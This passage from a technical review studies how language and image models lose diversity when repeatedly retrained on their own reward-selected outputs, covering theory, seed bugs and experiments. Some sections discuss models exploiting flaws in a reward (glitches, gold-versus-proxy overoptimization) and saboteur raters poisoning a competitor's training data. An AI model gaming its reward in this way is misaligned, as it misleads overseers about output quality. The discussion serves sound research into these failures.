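Ferbach and colleagues describe this result as a loss of diversity, but the predicted outcome is only that all outputs have the highest reward. How much diversity is lost depends on how many outputs tie for that reward. In the earlier word problem, a checker rewards the two correct methods equally, so they stay in their ratio of five to three after any number of rounds. A learned reward model may give every text a slightly different score. If so, no outputs tie, and repeated training moves the model toward a single output for each prompt.

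One of Ferbach and colleagues' experiments includes such a tie. The data were points on a plane in eight clusters. The reward was higher for points closer to the center of one cluster, but all points within a distance of 1 from that center got the same top reward. The researchers added this rule to keep the model's outputs from shrinking to a single point. Over five rounds of retraining, the model stopped producing points in the other seven clusters.

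### Rewards without a maximum

The proof requires the reward to have an upper limit. If rewards are instead normally distributed with variance σ², multiplying the density by exp(r) raises the average by σ² and leaves the variance unchanged. Every later round does the same, so the average rises without limit and the spread of rewards never shrinks. Any trait that changes linearly with reward, with equal scatter at every reward level, also keeps its full spread while its average shifts.

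Ferbach and colleagues defend their assumption by noting that pixel values are bounded, so a continuous reward for images must be bounded too. There are finitely many texts of limited length, so one of them must have the highest reward. But the bound on reward may be too far away to matter in the first few rounds, when the normal case may describe the loop better.

The normal case can't last either. With σ = 1, ten rounds would raise the average reward by ten standard deviations. The starting model would produce an output that good less than once in 10²³ tries, so no real sample would contain one. Once better outputs run out, the rewards of the kept outputs cluster near the best available, and the spread shrinks.

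### How fast small advantages grow

The following calculations are original. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and the reward of one is 0.1 higher. People comparing the two directly would pick the higher-reward answer 52.5% of the time, a preference that a small survey would miss. Each large-K round multiplies the odds in favor of that answer by exp(0.1). After three rounds the odds are 1.35 to 1, so the model gives the higher-reward answer 57% of the time. After thirty rounds the odds are exp(3), or about 20 to 1, and the model gives it 95% of the time.

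Best-of-n amplifies small differences much more because it depends only on which reward is higher. If the model gives only these two answers, each half the time, best-of-4 returns the lower-scoring one only when all four samples are that answer, which has a 1 in 16 chance. A single round therefore raises the higher-scoring answer's share from 50% to 94%, even if the rewards differ by only 0.001. Rounding the rewards so that trivial differences become ties would preserve more variety.

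Rounds of best-of-n also compound quickly. If F(x) is the chance that an output's reward is at most x, one round of best-of-4 changes it to F(x)⁴, and a second changes it to F(x)¹⁶. After five rounds the exponent is 4⁵, so five exact rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,024, although the developer never compares more than four outputs at a time.

With normally distributed rewards, the average after five rounds is 3.25 standard deviations above the original average, and the spread of rewards is 35% of its original value. Other traits narrow much less. Under the normal model, a trait that correlates .50 with reward still keeps 88% of its spread after five rounds, just above the lower limit of 87% given earlier. Repeated rounds add little narrowing for such a trait as long as the reward stays the same. If each round used a different reward, the trait could lose some spread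 each time.

Compounding is more dangerous when the reward is wrong. In the earlier example of rare glitches that inflate the reward, one round of best-of-4 is nearly harmless, but four rounds are equivalent to best-of-256, which nearly always selects a glitch. In the earlier example where quality rises with reward and then falls, one round of best-of-4 raises average quality from .40 to .49, but a second lowers it to .30 and a third to .11, so a gain in the first round doesn't show that a second would help.

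### Losing tied answers by chance

The convergence theorem assumes unlimited samples. Real training keeps a limited number of outputs per prompt, so equally rated answers can disappear by chance. Geneticists call this process drift, the random loss of gene variants in small populations.

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers that the model gives equally often and that get the same reward. Each round, the developer keeps four correct outputs at random, and the next model copies their proportions. In the first round, there is a one in eight chance that all four are the same answer, and then the other disappears permanently. The chance that one answer has disappeared is 50% after three rounds and 72% after five. Rare answers are more likely to disappear. If an answer makes up only 5% of the model's correct outputs, a random four will leave it out 81% of the time.

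Diversity falls more slowly when the developer keeps more outputs per prompt. If the developer keeps m, each round multiplies the chance that two outputs differ by 1 − 1/m on average. With m = 64, that chance would still be 92% of its starting value after five rounds. Removing duplicate solutions, as Yuan, Yuan and colleagues did, also slows the loss, because a rare solution that appears once then counts as much as a common one.

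Best-of-n keeps only one output per prompt, so after one round, a model that memorized its training data would give only one answer to each prompt. In practice, a model learns from thousands of prompts at once. If half of the kept answers to similar problems use algebra and half use arithmetic, the model can learn to use each method half the time, even though it saw only one answer to each problem. Chance is therefore more likely to eliminate answers specific to one prompt than to eliminate general methods or styles.

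### Adding original data

A developer can copy the employer's advantage by bringing in material that the loop did not select. Let α be the share of each round's training data that comes from a fixed original source, such as human writing or outputs of the starting model. With p₀ as the distribution of that source, the update becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = α·p₀(x) + (1 − α)·pₜ(x)·Hₜ(x)

The second term can't be negative, so no output's probability ever falls below α times its original value. If half the data are original, every output keeps at least half its original probability, no matter how many rounds follow or how bad the reward is.

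Ferbach and colleagues prove that selection still helps in this case, because the average of exp(r) stays above its starting value in every round. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move when the selected share of the data is below 1/K. With K = 4 and 20% selected data, no output can become more than four times as probable as it was at the start.

They tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes, such as airplanes and cats. In each round, an image generator made 50,000 pictures, and the selection rule kept 2,500 to train the next version. The rewards came from a separate classifier that correctly identifies 92% of test photographs.

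When the reward was the classifier's estimate that a picture showed an airplane, the generator moved over ten rounds toward making only airplanes, as expected. The next reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew steadily more uneven. Three separate runs gave similar results.

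The researchers then repeated the confidence experiment with two-thirds real photographs in the training data. The classes stayed close to even, while the average reward rose and then leveled off. The classes were more even than the floor guarantees, since a minimum of 6.7% of the pictures per class would still allow one class to grow to 40%.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the theory and find a formula for the final distribution when K is very large. The final probability of each output is its original probability multiplied by

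α / (1 − (1 − α)·Q(x)/c)

where Q(x) is exp(r(x)) if all raters agree, and c is the average of Q in the final distribution. Suppose two answers start at 50% each, and one has a reward one point higher. Without original data, the other answer eventually disappears. With 10% original data, it keeps about 8%, and with 50% it keeps about 33%. Even a small share of original data prevents a complete loss, but a large share also gives up most of the gain in reward.

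For finite K, Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop settles on a single final distribution if α is above (K − 1)/K, which is 75% for K = 4. They leave open whether it always settles when α is smaller. The floor on each output's probability holds either way.

They also prove that without original data, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can completely change where the loop ends. If two answers tie for the top, raising one's reward by 0.001 eventually eliminates the other. But at large K, the favored answer takes about 3,000 rounds to reach odds of 20 to 1, so this instability matters little to a developer who runs three rounds.

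### When the training target is already narrow

One run of reinforcement learning can be equivalent to thousands of rounds of selection. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.001 as a commonly used value of the penalty β. By the equivalence with repeated selection, this value sets the same target as 1,000 large-K rounds. If two answers start out equally probable and one has a reward 0.1 higher, the target makes it more than 10⁴³ times as probable. A training algorithm that worked perfectly would produce almost no variety, because the target has almost none.

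GX-Chen and colleagues derive this from the ratio between any two outputs in the target distribution:

log[p(y₁)/p(y₂)] = log[p₀(y₁)/p₀(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

where p₀ is the starting model and R is the reward. The formula leads to narrow targets in two ways. If rewards differ, a small β magnifies the difference enormously. If rewards are equal, as they are for correct answers in mathematics, the last term is zero and the starting ratio stays as it was. A correct answer that was a thousand times rarer than another remains a thousand times rarer, whatever the penalty.

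Adjusting the penalty is a poor way to balance outputs. In one of the paper's examples, one output has a reward of 0.75 and another 1.0, but the starting model produces the first about 6.7 times as often. The two become equally probable only when the penalty weight β is about 0.132. A larger β favors the more common output, and a smaller β favors the one with the higher reward. With many outputs, no single β can balance them all.

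Researchers disagree about whether a different penalty would help. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the new model's outputs. Forward KL averages over the starting model's outputs, so it heavily penalizes the new model for abandoning any of them. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the two matters less than the size of β and the rewards, while Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call that choice a neglected key to preventing the loss of diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for forward KL partly supports Li and Zhou's view. For two equally probable answers with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the odds favoring the higher-scoring answer are about 200 to 1 under forward KL and 10⁴³ to 1 under reverse KL, so forward KL preserves the lower-scoring answer, but with a share of only 0.5%.

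Their remedy is to change the reward so that the target itself is varied. The method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for what counts as a good output and picks one good output, z, that the starting model produces often. Every good output y then gets the reward

R(z) + β·[log p₀(z) − log p₀(y)]

The bonus for being rare exactly cancels the starting model's preference, so all good outputs are equally probable in the target. This bonus can be small. If the starting model gives one correct answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and β is 0.01, a bonus of 0.022 for the rarer answer makes the two equally probable.

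GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write either a 1 or a 2, with the same reward for both. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model wrote more often. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

Their theory doesn't fully explain the failures in ordinary training. When rewards are equal, the target keeps the starting model's ratio between 1 and 2, so a perfectly trained model would still write both. Some runs even settled on 2, the less likely number. Chance is a more plausible cause. If one number happens to appear more often in a batch, training reinforces it, and a weak penalty does little to counteract this.

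*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty can only oppose. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Two outcomes with equal rewards would then be equally common, whatever the starting model preferred.

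MARA's results on more realistic tasks were mixed. On open-ended questions, the better of its two versions averaged 4.6 functionally different answers per question, compared with 4.0 for both the starting model and GRPO. But by embedding distance, its answers were no more varied than GRPO's, at 0.193, and less varied than the starting model's, at 0.220. In a search for drug molecules, it usually found somewhat more different high-scoring molecules than a standard method, but they did not cover a clearly wider range of structures. Even when all good outputs are equally probable, some good ideas can be more probable than others, because one idea may account for thousands of outputs.

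MARA also relies on the reward being accurate. If a rare output gets above the threshold by exploiting a flaw in the reward, the bonus makes it as common as the outputs whose high scores are accurate.

### Raters who disagree

The theorems so far assume that the same reward function applies to every choice. Zhao and colleagues let raters' opinions vary by adding random noise to each candidate's reward. If the noise has the same distribution for all outputs, the loop still ends with the outputs that have the highest average reward. If people disagree more about some outputs, those outputs gain an advantage, because exp(r) rises more for a high opinion than it falls for an equally low one. When opinions of an output are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, its advantage over an output everyone agrees on equals half a point of reward.

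Disagreement of this kind averages out into a single score, so it doesn't preserve variety, but consistent differences in taste can. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) assume that one group makes a fixed share q of the choices and another group makes the rest. A group that makes 30% of the choices always picks 30% of the training data. When its favorite outputs become rarer in the pool, they still fill much of that 30%, so their numbers recover.

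Falahati and colleagues prove that both kinds of favorites survive if each group clearly prefers its own, and that the final shares approach q and 1 − q as the preferences become stronger. If preferences are weaker, each group sometimes picks the other's favorites, and this mostly benefits the majority. Their large-K update gives an exact answer in a simple case with two kinds of output, where each group rates its own favorite g points higher. The final share of the first group's favorite is

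(q·(e^g + 1) − 1) / (e^g − 1)

or zero if this is negative. The table gives the results for a minority and for two equal groups.

| Reward gap between the two kinds | Group makes 10% of choices | Group makes 30% of choices | Group makes 50% of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0% | 7% | 50% |
| 2 points | 0% | 24% | 50% |
| 3 points | 6% | 28% | 50% |

A minority with mild preferences can eventually lose all influence on the outputs, even though it keeps taking part in the selection. With a gap of one point, this happens to any group that makes less than 27% of the choices.

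In Falahati and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, minority preferences fared worse than the theory of well-separated preferences predicts. The experiments used the same image setup as Ferbach and colleagues, with each group favoring one class. Selection preserved variety when the groups had equal influence. With two groups, the diversity of classes was equivalent to about three equally common classes, and with five groups it was equivalent to about five. But when a minority group made 30% of the choices, a single class made up more than 99% of the pictures.

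### Raters who want the wrong thing

The same mathematics applies to sabotage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform, so that the competitor's next model trains on those outputs. The paper shows that honest users' average reward is guaranteed to keep rising if the saboteurs' scores are positively correlated with the honest ones, but not if the correlation is negative.

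The reason is that, in any round of selection, the average of a trait changes by exactly its covariance with the selection weight Hₜ(x), measured among the current model's outputs. The same rule applies when the reward is misspecified, so true quality improves only while its covariance with the selection weight is positive. A covariance that is positive in the first round may not stay positive, because selection changes the pool of outputs.

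The table of long-run shares also covers the case where the minority are saboteurs. If they make 10% of the choices, no bad outputs remain in the long run when the gap is one or two points, but a gap of three points preserves some unwanted variety, with 6% of outputs staying bad.

Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data isn't a sufficient defense. Their proof gives a lower limit on the average reward, so it shows only that a guarantee is missing, not that harm must follow. But an example with two kinds of output confirms their conclusion. Suppose 90% of a model's outputs are good at the start, and saboteurs make 30% of the choices with a gap of three points. The share of good outputs eventually falls to 72% without original data and to about 82% when half the data is original, so the original data roughly halves the drop.

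### Assumptions that real training breaks

Nearly all of these results assume that each new model learns the selected distribution exactly. A real model trained briefly moves only partway toward it, which slows the loop. Under exact learning, it also wouldn't matter whether a round starts from the base model or from the previous round's model. In practice, restarting from the base model, as STaR and its successors do, probably preserves some of the base model's behavior, which may protect variety in the same way as mixing in original data.

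The theorems also assume a fixed reward, but developers often change the reward, the filter or the prompts between rounds. Changing the reward can stop the model from exploiting a particular flaw. It can also remove variety that survived under the old reward, because outputs that used to score equally may now score differently.

The least realistic assumption may be that each prompt has a separate pool of outputs. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns from one affects the others. If a method disappears by chance from the outputs for one problem, the model may recover it from similar problems where it survived. But if selection favors short answers to mathematics prompts, the model may also start writing shorter essays, even though no essays were included in the selection.

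## Experiments that retrain models on filtered outputs

A model trained on its own filtered outputs may become less varied for three reasons. The reward may score some kinds of output higher than others. Retraining on its own text may reduce variety under any filter, because each model copies the previous one imperfectly. Or the training set may be so small that rare outputs drop out by chance. To tell these causes apart, an experiment has to change one and hold the other two fixed. The most useful control is a loop that retrains on the same number of outputs, picked at random.

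### Loops with no reward

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known retraining loop, which uses no reward to select outputs. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation of every passage, the next model was trained only on those continuations, and the process repeated for several generations. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, was 34 for the model trained on real articles and rose by 20 to 28 points after training on generated text. It rose only slightly when a random 10% of the real text was kept in each round.

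By the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits that had tails of different colors. Later models mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, plus some that it would almost never have produced.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse mainly to finite samples. In their mathematical model, drift continues until only one output is left. But in their experiment they generated text by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and involves no random draws. Rare continuations therefore disappeared mainly because the search excludes them, rather than by chance. This means the loop selected its training data by probability instead of by reward.

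Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that collapse depends on discarding the old data. They trained small language models on short children's stories, had each model write as many new stories as the original set contained, and trained a new model from scratch each round. Error on held-out stories from the original set kept rising when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

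The combined dataset is also larger, so they ran a third version in which the dataset grew by the same amount but contained only model-generated data. Error still rose, though more slowly. Their analysis of a simple linear model shows the same ordering. Replacing the data each round adds one unit of error per round, or ten units after ten rounds. Growing the dataset with only generated data adds 1/i units in round i, or about 2.9 after ten rounds. Adding generated data to the original data adds 1/i² units in round i, or about 1.5 after ten rounds, and the total never exceeds 1.65. More samples therefore slow the growth in error, but error still grows without limit unless the original data are kept.

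Error rose faster when the models sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which favors likely words, than at 1.0, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. It still rose at 1.0, so retraining does some harm even without a preference for likely text.

Accumulating data protects diversity less well than it protects test error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on photographs of faces. When new data replaced the old, the generators ended up producing essentially one face. When data accumulated, the faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

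### Random numbers that repeat

Some of the fastest losses of diversity come from how the code sets its random seed. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares two training loops whose scripts differed only in the line that set the seed. Both used StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model. In each generation, the model continued 4,200 Wikipedia prompts, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. After three generations, the share of four-word sequences that were unique had fallen from 0.98 to 0.15 in one loop and only to 0.95 in the other.

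The program they used, vLLM, picks each token (a word or part of a word) by drawing a random number for every token in the vocabulary and choosing the one with the highest ratio of probability to draw. If a whole batch of requests shares one seed, every request gets the same draws at the same step. A token with a very small draw then wins in many unrelated texts at once. Liu and Han show that a token with probability p and draw x appears in a share

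w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

of the texts. With p = 10% and x = 0.1, for example, the token appears in 41% of them. If the next model learns that share exactly and meets the same draw again, the share rises to 86%, and one round later to 98%. If the draw is new each time, the average share stays at 10%.

Liu and Han tested sharing and repetition separately, with two versions of StableLM.

| Seeds | Unique sequences after three generations, 1.6B model | Unique sequences after three generations, 3B model |
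|---|---|---|
| Shared by all requests, same every generation | .152 | .051 |
| Shared by all requests, new every generation | .955 | .981 |
| Separate for each request, same every generation | .998 | .999 |
| Separate for each request, new every generation | .999 | 1.000 |

Fast collapse needed both conditions. Across seven models from five families, between 4.5% and 38% of sequences were unique with a repeated shared seed, compared with at least 98% with independent seeds. Part of the damage also remains in the weights. When the collapsed 1.6B model generated text with independent seeds, the unique share recovered to 82%, but 46% of the texts still contained the phrase that had come to dominate its output.

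Liu and Han also found signs of this copying in data released with an earlier peer-reviewed study of model collapse by Kazdan and colleagues. Three quarters of the texts from one round occurred 54 to 60 times each, about as often as expected if a shared seed had copied them. Liu and Han don't claim to know how much the duplication affected that study's results. Duplication from a shared seed can't explain the results of Shumailov and colleagues, because beam search uses no random draws, and it did not occur in Liu and Han's own loops at a temperature of 0.7.

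With independent seeds, five of eight models drifted slowly, and their perplexity rose by about 33% to 100%. The other three became incoherent. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, wrote long runs of brackets and punctuation in 93% of its texts, yet its share of unique sequences stayed near 1, so its output would have seemed almost perfectly diverse if judged only by counting unique phrases.

Liu and Han restarted from the base model in every round, as STaR does. When they instead continued from the previous generation's weights, the 1.6B model's diversity and perplexity were about the same after three generations. This suggests that any narrowing is passed on mainly through the training text, at least in one small model with no reward.

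### Several models in one loop

Models can also train on each other's text. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each of ten rounds, they pooled the text all the copies wrote, shuffled it and divided it equally again. They used no reward, and most of the runs used beam search.

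The single model did best at first, because it had all the real data, but it then deteriorated quickly. The group of sixteen started much worse but improved. Averaged over ten rounds, the group of four had the lowest perplexity; with a larger version of the model, the group of sixteen did. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text helped the single model most, but groups still did better. Using random sampling instead of beam search improved the single model only marginally overall, so beam search doesn't seem to be the main cause of the deterioration in this loop.

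In a group of sixteen, each model gets fifteen sixteenths of its training text from the others, but it also trains on only a sixteenth as much text, and less training on bad data could help by itself. Hodel and West's follow-up analyses found that neither the amount of data nor overfitting fully accounts for the difference, so retraining on a model's own text remains a plausible cause. But they measured how well the models predict real text, so the experiment doesn't show that a group's outputs stay more varied.

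### Early experiments with a reward

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-n and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and found that reinforcement learning made outputs less diverse than supervised fine-tuning did. Best-of-n applies a reward without retraining the model, so if reinforcement learning narrows outputs more than best-of-n does at the same average reward, the extra loss of diversity must come from the training.

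*Back to Basics* (2024) compared reward-ranked fine-tuning, which trains on top-ranked outputs, with three reinforcement learning methods on dialogue data. All four methods produced similar shares of distinct words. The share of distinct word pairs tended to be slightly lower for methods that reached higher rewards.

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) followed models over many rounds of filtering, which neither comparison above did. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human solutions, then repeatedly sampled 50 answers per problem and trained on the correct answers, on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or on the two alternately. On grade-school mathematics, five rounds of training on correct answers raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 41.6% to 53.9%. Gains usually leveled off after four or five rounds.

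In Mistral-7B, one of the models tested, variety in wording, in meaning (measured by embedding distance) and in the equations used all fell over the rounds, whichever method was used. Variety fell among both correct and incorrect answers when they were measured separately, so the removal of errors alone can't explain the loss.

Wu and colleagues then gave the first fine-tuned model up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had missed but later models had solved. It solved nearly all of them, so training had mostly raised the probability of answers the model could already produce. Models trained only on correct solutions to grade-school problems also got worse at harder algebra problems.

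These results are consistent with selection narrowing a model, but also with the other explanations. Each model continued from the previous one and saw the same training problems every round, which could reduce variety even without a filter. Wu and colleagues did not run a loop with randomly chosen answers, so their experiment can't show how much of the loss of variety came from choosing correct ones.

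### Random selection as a control

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) provide part of this missing comparison in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, though only for one round. They trained Qwen3-4B on five of its own unfiltered solutions to each of a set of programming problems. If the solutions are independent samples, the ideal training target is the distribution the model already has, so training should not change the model.

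Retraining once on unfiltered text had no consistent effect on diversity in this model. Fithian and colleagues measured how much the structure of programs that passed the tests differed, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training, this measure fell from .072 to .043 on one set of problems, but rose from .051 to .058 on another and from .057 to .073 on the third. Retraining alone is therefore unlikely to cause large losses in a single round, but small errors can still build up over several.

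Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, ran six rounds of generation and retraining. In each round, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 80 documents on 40 topics, and the next version trained on 40 of those documents, continuing from the previous weights. One loop chose the 40 documents at random, as a control. Another chose those with the least internal repetition, measured by the average number of words it takes, from each point in a document, to form a sequence that has not appeared before. In a 1,024-word document, an average of four words gives a score of 2.5 bits per word, and an average of ten gives 1.

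After six rounds, documents from the random loop scored 0.79 and those from the filtered loop scored 1.43. The filtered loop's documents also had 42% more distinct three-word sequences and a 30% larger vocabulary. Both loops trained on the same number of the model's own documents, so the choice of documents caused the difference. Selection can therefore slow the loss of variety, although it can also cause it.

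A third loop kept the documents in which the model's next-word predictions were least certain. This had no significant effect on vocabulary or repetition, apparently because the uncertainty depended mostly on the topic. A filter that seems likely to favor variety may therefore not do so.

Mitchell's filter and his measures both count repeated phrases, so the experiment doesn't show whether the documents contained more varied ideas. He also ran only one chain per condition. His very small p-values compare the 80 final documents, not how much a second chain under the same rule would have differed. With only 40 training documents per round, chance could matter a good deal.

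### Sampling different approaches

If independent samples mostly repeat a model's most common solution, a developer can ask for different ones. In the main version of their method, Fithian and colleagues showed the model its earlier solutions and asked for a different one. They then removed the earlier solutions from the prompt and trained on each answer as if the model had written it independently. Structural variety among passing programs rose to between .264 and .308.

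The chance that at least one of 100 attempts passed rose by 10.8 to 12.5 percentage points on the three sets of problems, while the change in the control ranged from −3.4 to +1.8 points. But single-attempt accuracy fell from 75.7% to 73.5% on the easiest set and from 35.7% to 29.3% on the hardest. Removing incorrect solutions before training made relatively little difference. Training a model on its own text evidently doesn't have to narrow it, if the text is more varied than what the model would normally write.

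Gurung and colleagues' comparison adds a correctness filter. They trained Qwen3-4B on difficult programming problems, which the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. In the standard version, the model wrote four independent solutions and trained on the correct ones. In the diverse versions, it first used one extra call per problem to plan four different approaches, either as a list or as branches of a decision tree, and then wrote one solution for each. The table shows results on difficult problems from two other benchmarks.

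| Training data | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 independent solutions, correct ones kept | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 64 independent solutions at high temperature, correct ones kept | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| 4 solutions from a tree, correct ones kept | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| 4 solutions from a tree, incorrect ones kept | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| 4 solutions from a list, correct ones kept | 1.8% | 17.5% |
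| 4 solutions from a list, incorrect ones kept | 1.1% | 14.8% |

Standard rejection-sampling fine-tuning left pass@64 unchanged on these problems. The diverse versions did much better, only partly because they found more correct answers. With four solutions per problem, tree sampling solved 155 of the 1,833 training problems, compared with 42 for independent sampling. But independent sampling with 64 solutions at high temperature solved more than twice as many as the tree and still produced a weaker model than the tree did.

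Models trained on wrong but varied solutions beat models trained on correct but independent ones. Gurung and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than correctness. The programming results somewhat overstate this effect. On such hard problems, the model writes many more wrong answers than right ones, so the wrong-answer training sets were probably much larger.

They also had models plan the next part of a story, this time using training sets of equal size. After training on the best plans from a tree, the chance that at least one of eight plans met a medium standard was 10.6%, compared with 7.5% after training on the worst plans from a tree and 6.8% after training on the best independent plans. Even the worst of the more diverse tree plans therefore beat the best independent plans, but only by 0.7 percentage points, while choosing the best tree plans over the worst added 3.1.

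Gurung and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the programming models. Pass@64 rose from 15.5% to 18.0% for the model trained on solutions from a tree, but fell from 17.5% to 16.0% for the one trained on solutions from a list. The version that began with standard training rose from 5.2% to 10.9%. A varied starting point therefore remains useful, though later training can reduce its advantage. These experiments did not test repeated rounds of diverse sampling.

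### Counting every solution

In the number game Countdown, a player combines a few given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution, so researchers can measure exactly what share of them a model finds. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, sampled 320 answers to each of about 150 problems at several points during reinforcement learning. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model with PPO, a standard algorithm, and used public checkpoints of another trained with GRPO.

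| Model | Single-sample accuracy | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

Zhou and Li report that coverage fell 67% under PPO, counted from step 50. The trained model still found slightly more solutions than the untrained one, but the untrained model's coverage was low mostly because fewer than 3% of its answers were in a valid format. During training, the model first gained access to many solutions and then lost most of them.

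Part of the fall in coverage came from problems the model no longer solved at all. But coverage also fell, from 56.4% to 28.6%, on 58 problems the PPO model could solve at both step 50 and step 275.

The checker rewards all correct solutions equally, so in theory selection should preserve their proportions. If training had made every correct solution more likely by the same factor, 320 samples would have found more of them at step 275, but they found only a third as many. A preference built into the reward can't easily explain this loss. Feedback from limited samples is a more plausible cause. A correct solution that the model rarely produces is seldom rewarded, so training raises its probability less than that of more common solutions, and the model then produces it even less often.

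The PPO model could still complete types of solutions that it now rarely or never started on its own. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operation of one type of solution, the model at step 275 completed a solution of that type 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the hint. They also looked at 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but not once in 320 samples at step 275. Given one of these openings, the step-275 model completed the solution 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 model.

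Much of the loss may be reversible. Blending some of the later layers with their weights from step 50 raised coverage from 11.1% to 15.2% on a test set of 100 problems, without reducing accuracy. Asking the model to try a different method hardly helped.

Zhou and Li also fine-tuned a model on solutions listed by the program. It reached 33.3% accuracy and found 70.9% of all solutions, far more than the GRPO model at step 450. Training on only one listed solution per problem still gave a model that found 47.1%, and training on eight raised this to 76.6%. The one-solution result supports the idea that a model can learn a variety of methods from many problems even if each problem shows only one.

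They take these results as evidence that narrowing is specific to reinforcement learning on the model's own samples. The comparison doesn't show that, because it changes both the training method and the source of the solutions. A fairer test would be to fine-tune the model on its own correct answers, with duplicates removed, for several rounds.

Narrowing can also spread to questions the model has never solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* compares a model during reinforcement learning with its starting version, using the same number of samples from each. The trained model gave fewer different answers overall, including to unsolved questions. All its answers to those questions were wrong, so the reward could not favor one over another, and the loss of variety must have come from training on other questions.

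### A test that could separate the causes

None of these experiments varies selection and sample size separately over several rounds while keeping the source of the text the same. Countdown would be a good task for such an experiment, starting from a model that already formats its answers properly. Four loops would be enough to begin with.

| Outputs kept per problem | How the developer chooses them | What could reduce diversity |
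|---|---|---|
| 64 | At random | Mainly retraining |
| 4 | At random | Retraining and small samples |
| 64 | Correct answers only | Retraining and selection |
| 4 | Correct answers only | All three |

If all four loops lost solutions equally fast, retraining would be the main cause. If only the loops with four outputs lost solutions, the remedy would be to draw more samples, and a different reward wouldn't help. Each loop would need several independent runs, with a separate seed for every request so that repeated random numbers don't distort the results.

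A random set contains fewer correct answers than a filtered set of the same size, so it loses correct solutions to chance more quickly. To correct for this, the developer could draw random outputs until the set contains as many correct answers as the filtered one, keeping the wrong ones too. Coverage in a fixed number of samples would also favor the more accurate model. A better measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions, which doesn't depend on how often the model is right.

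Learned rewards seldom produce ties, so even this design would reveal little about them. To study their effect, the developer could add two more loops that give a slightly higher reward to solutions that begin with multiplication. The extra loss in those loops would measure how an arbitrary preference in the reward affects equally correct answers.

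## Experiments with a known true objective

A rising reward can mean that a model's outputs are improving or that the model is getting better at exploiting the reward's flaws. People could tell which by grading outputs throughout training, but that would take many ratings. Researchers therefore often replace the people with a large reward model, called the gold reward, and treat its scores as the true objective. The gold reward labels pairs of outputs, a smaller reward model (the proxy) learns from the labels, and the researchers select or train on the proxy's scores. Because gold scores don't require human raters, researchers can check the true objective at every stage and for any output, including rejected ones.

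### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. Their gold reward had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold reward first rose and later fell while the proxy's scores kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward followed

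best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how much the proxy's flaws reduce it. Under best-of-n, the gold reward falls back to its starting value at twice the distance where it peaks. Under reinforcement learning, it does so at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

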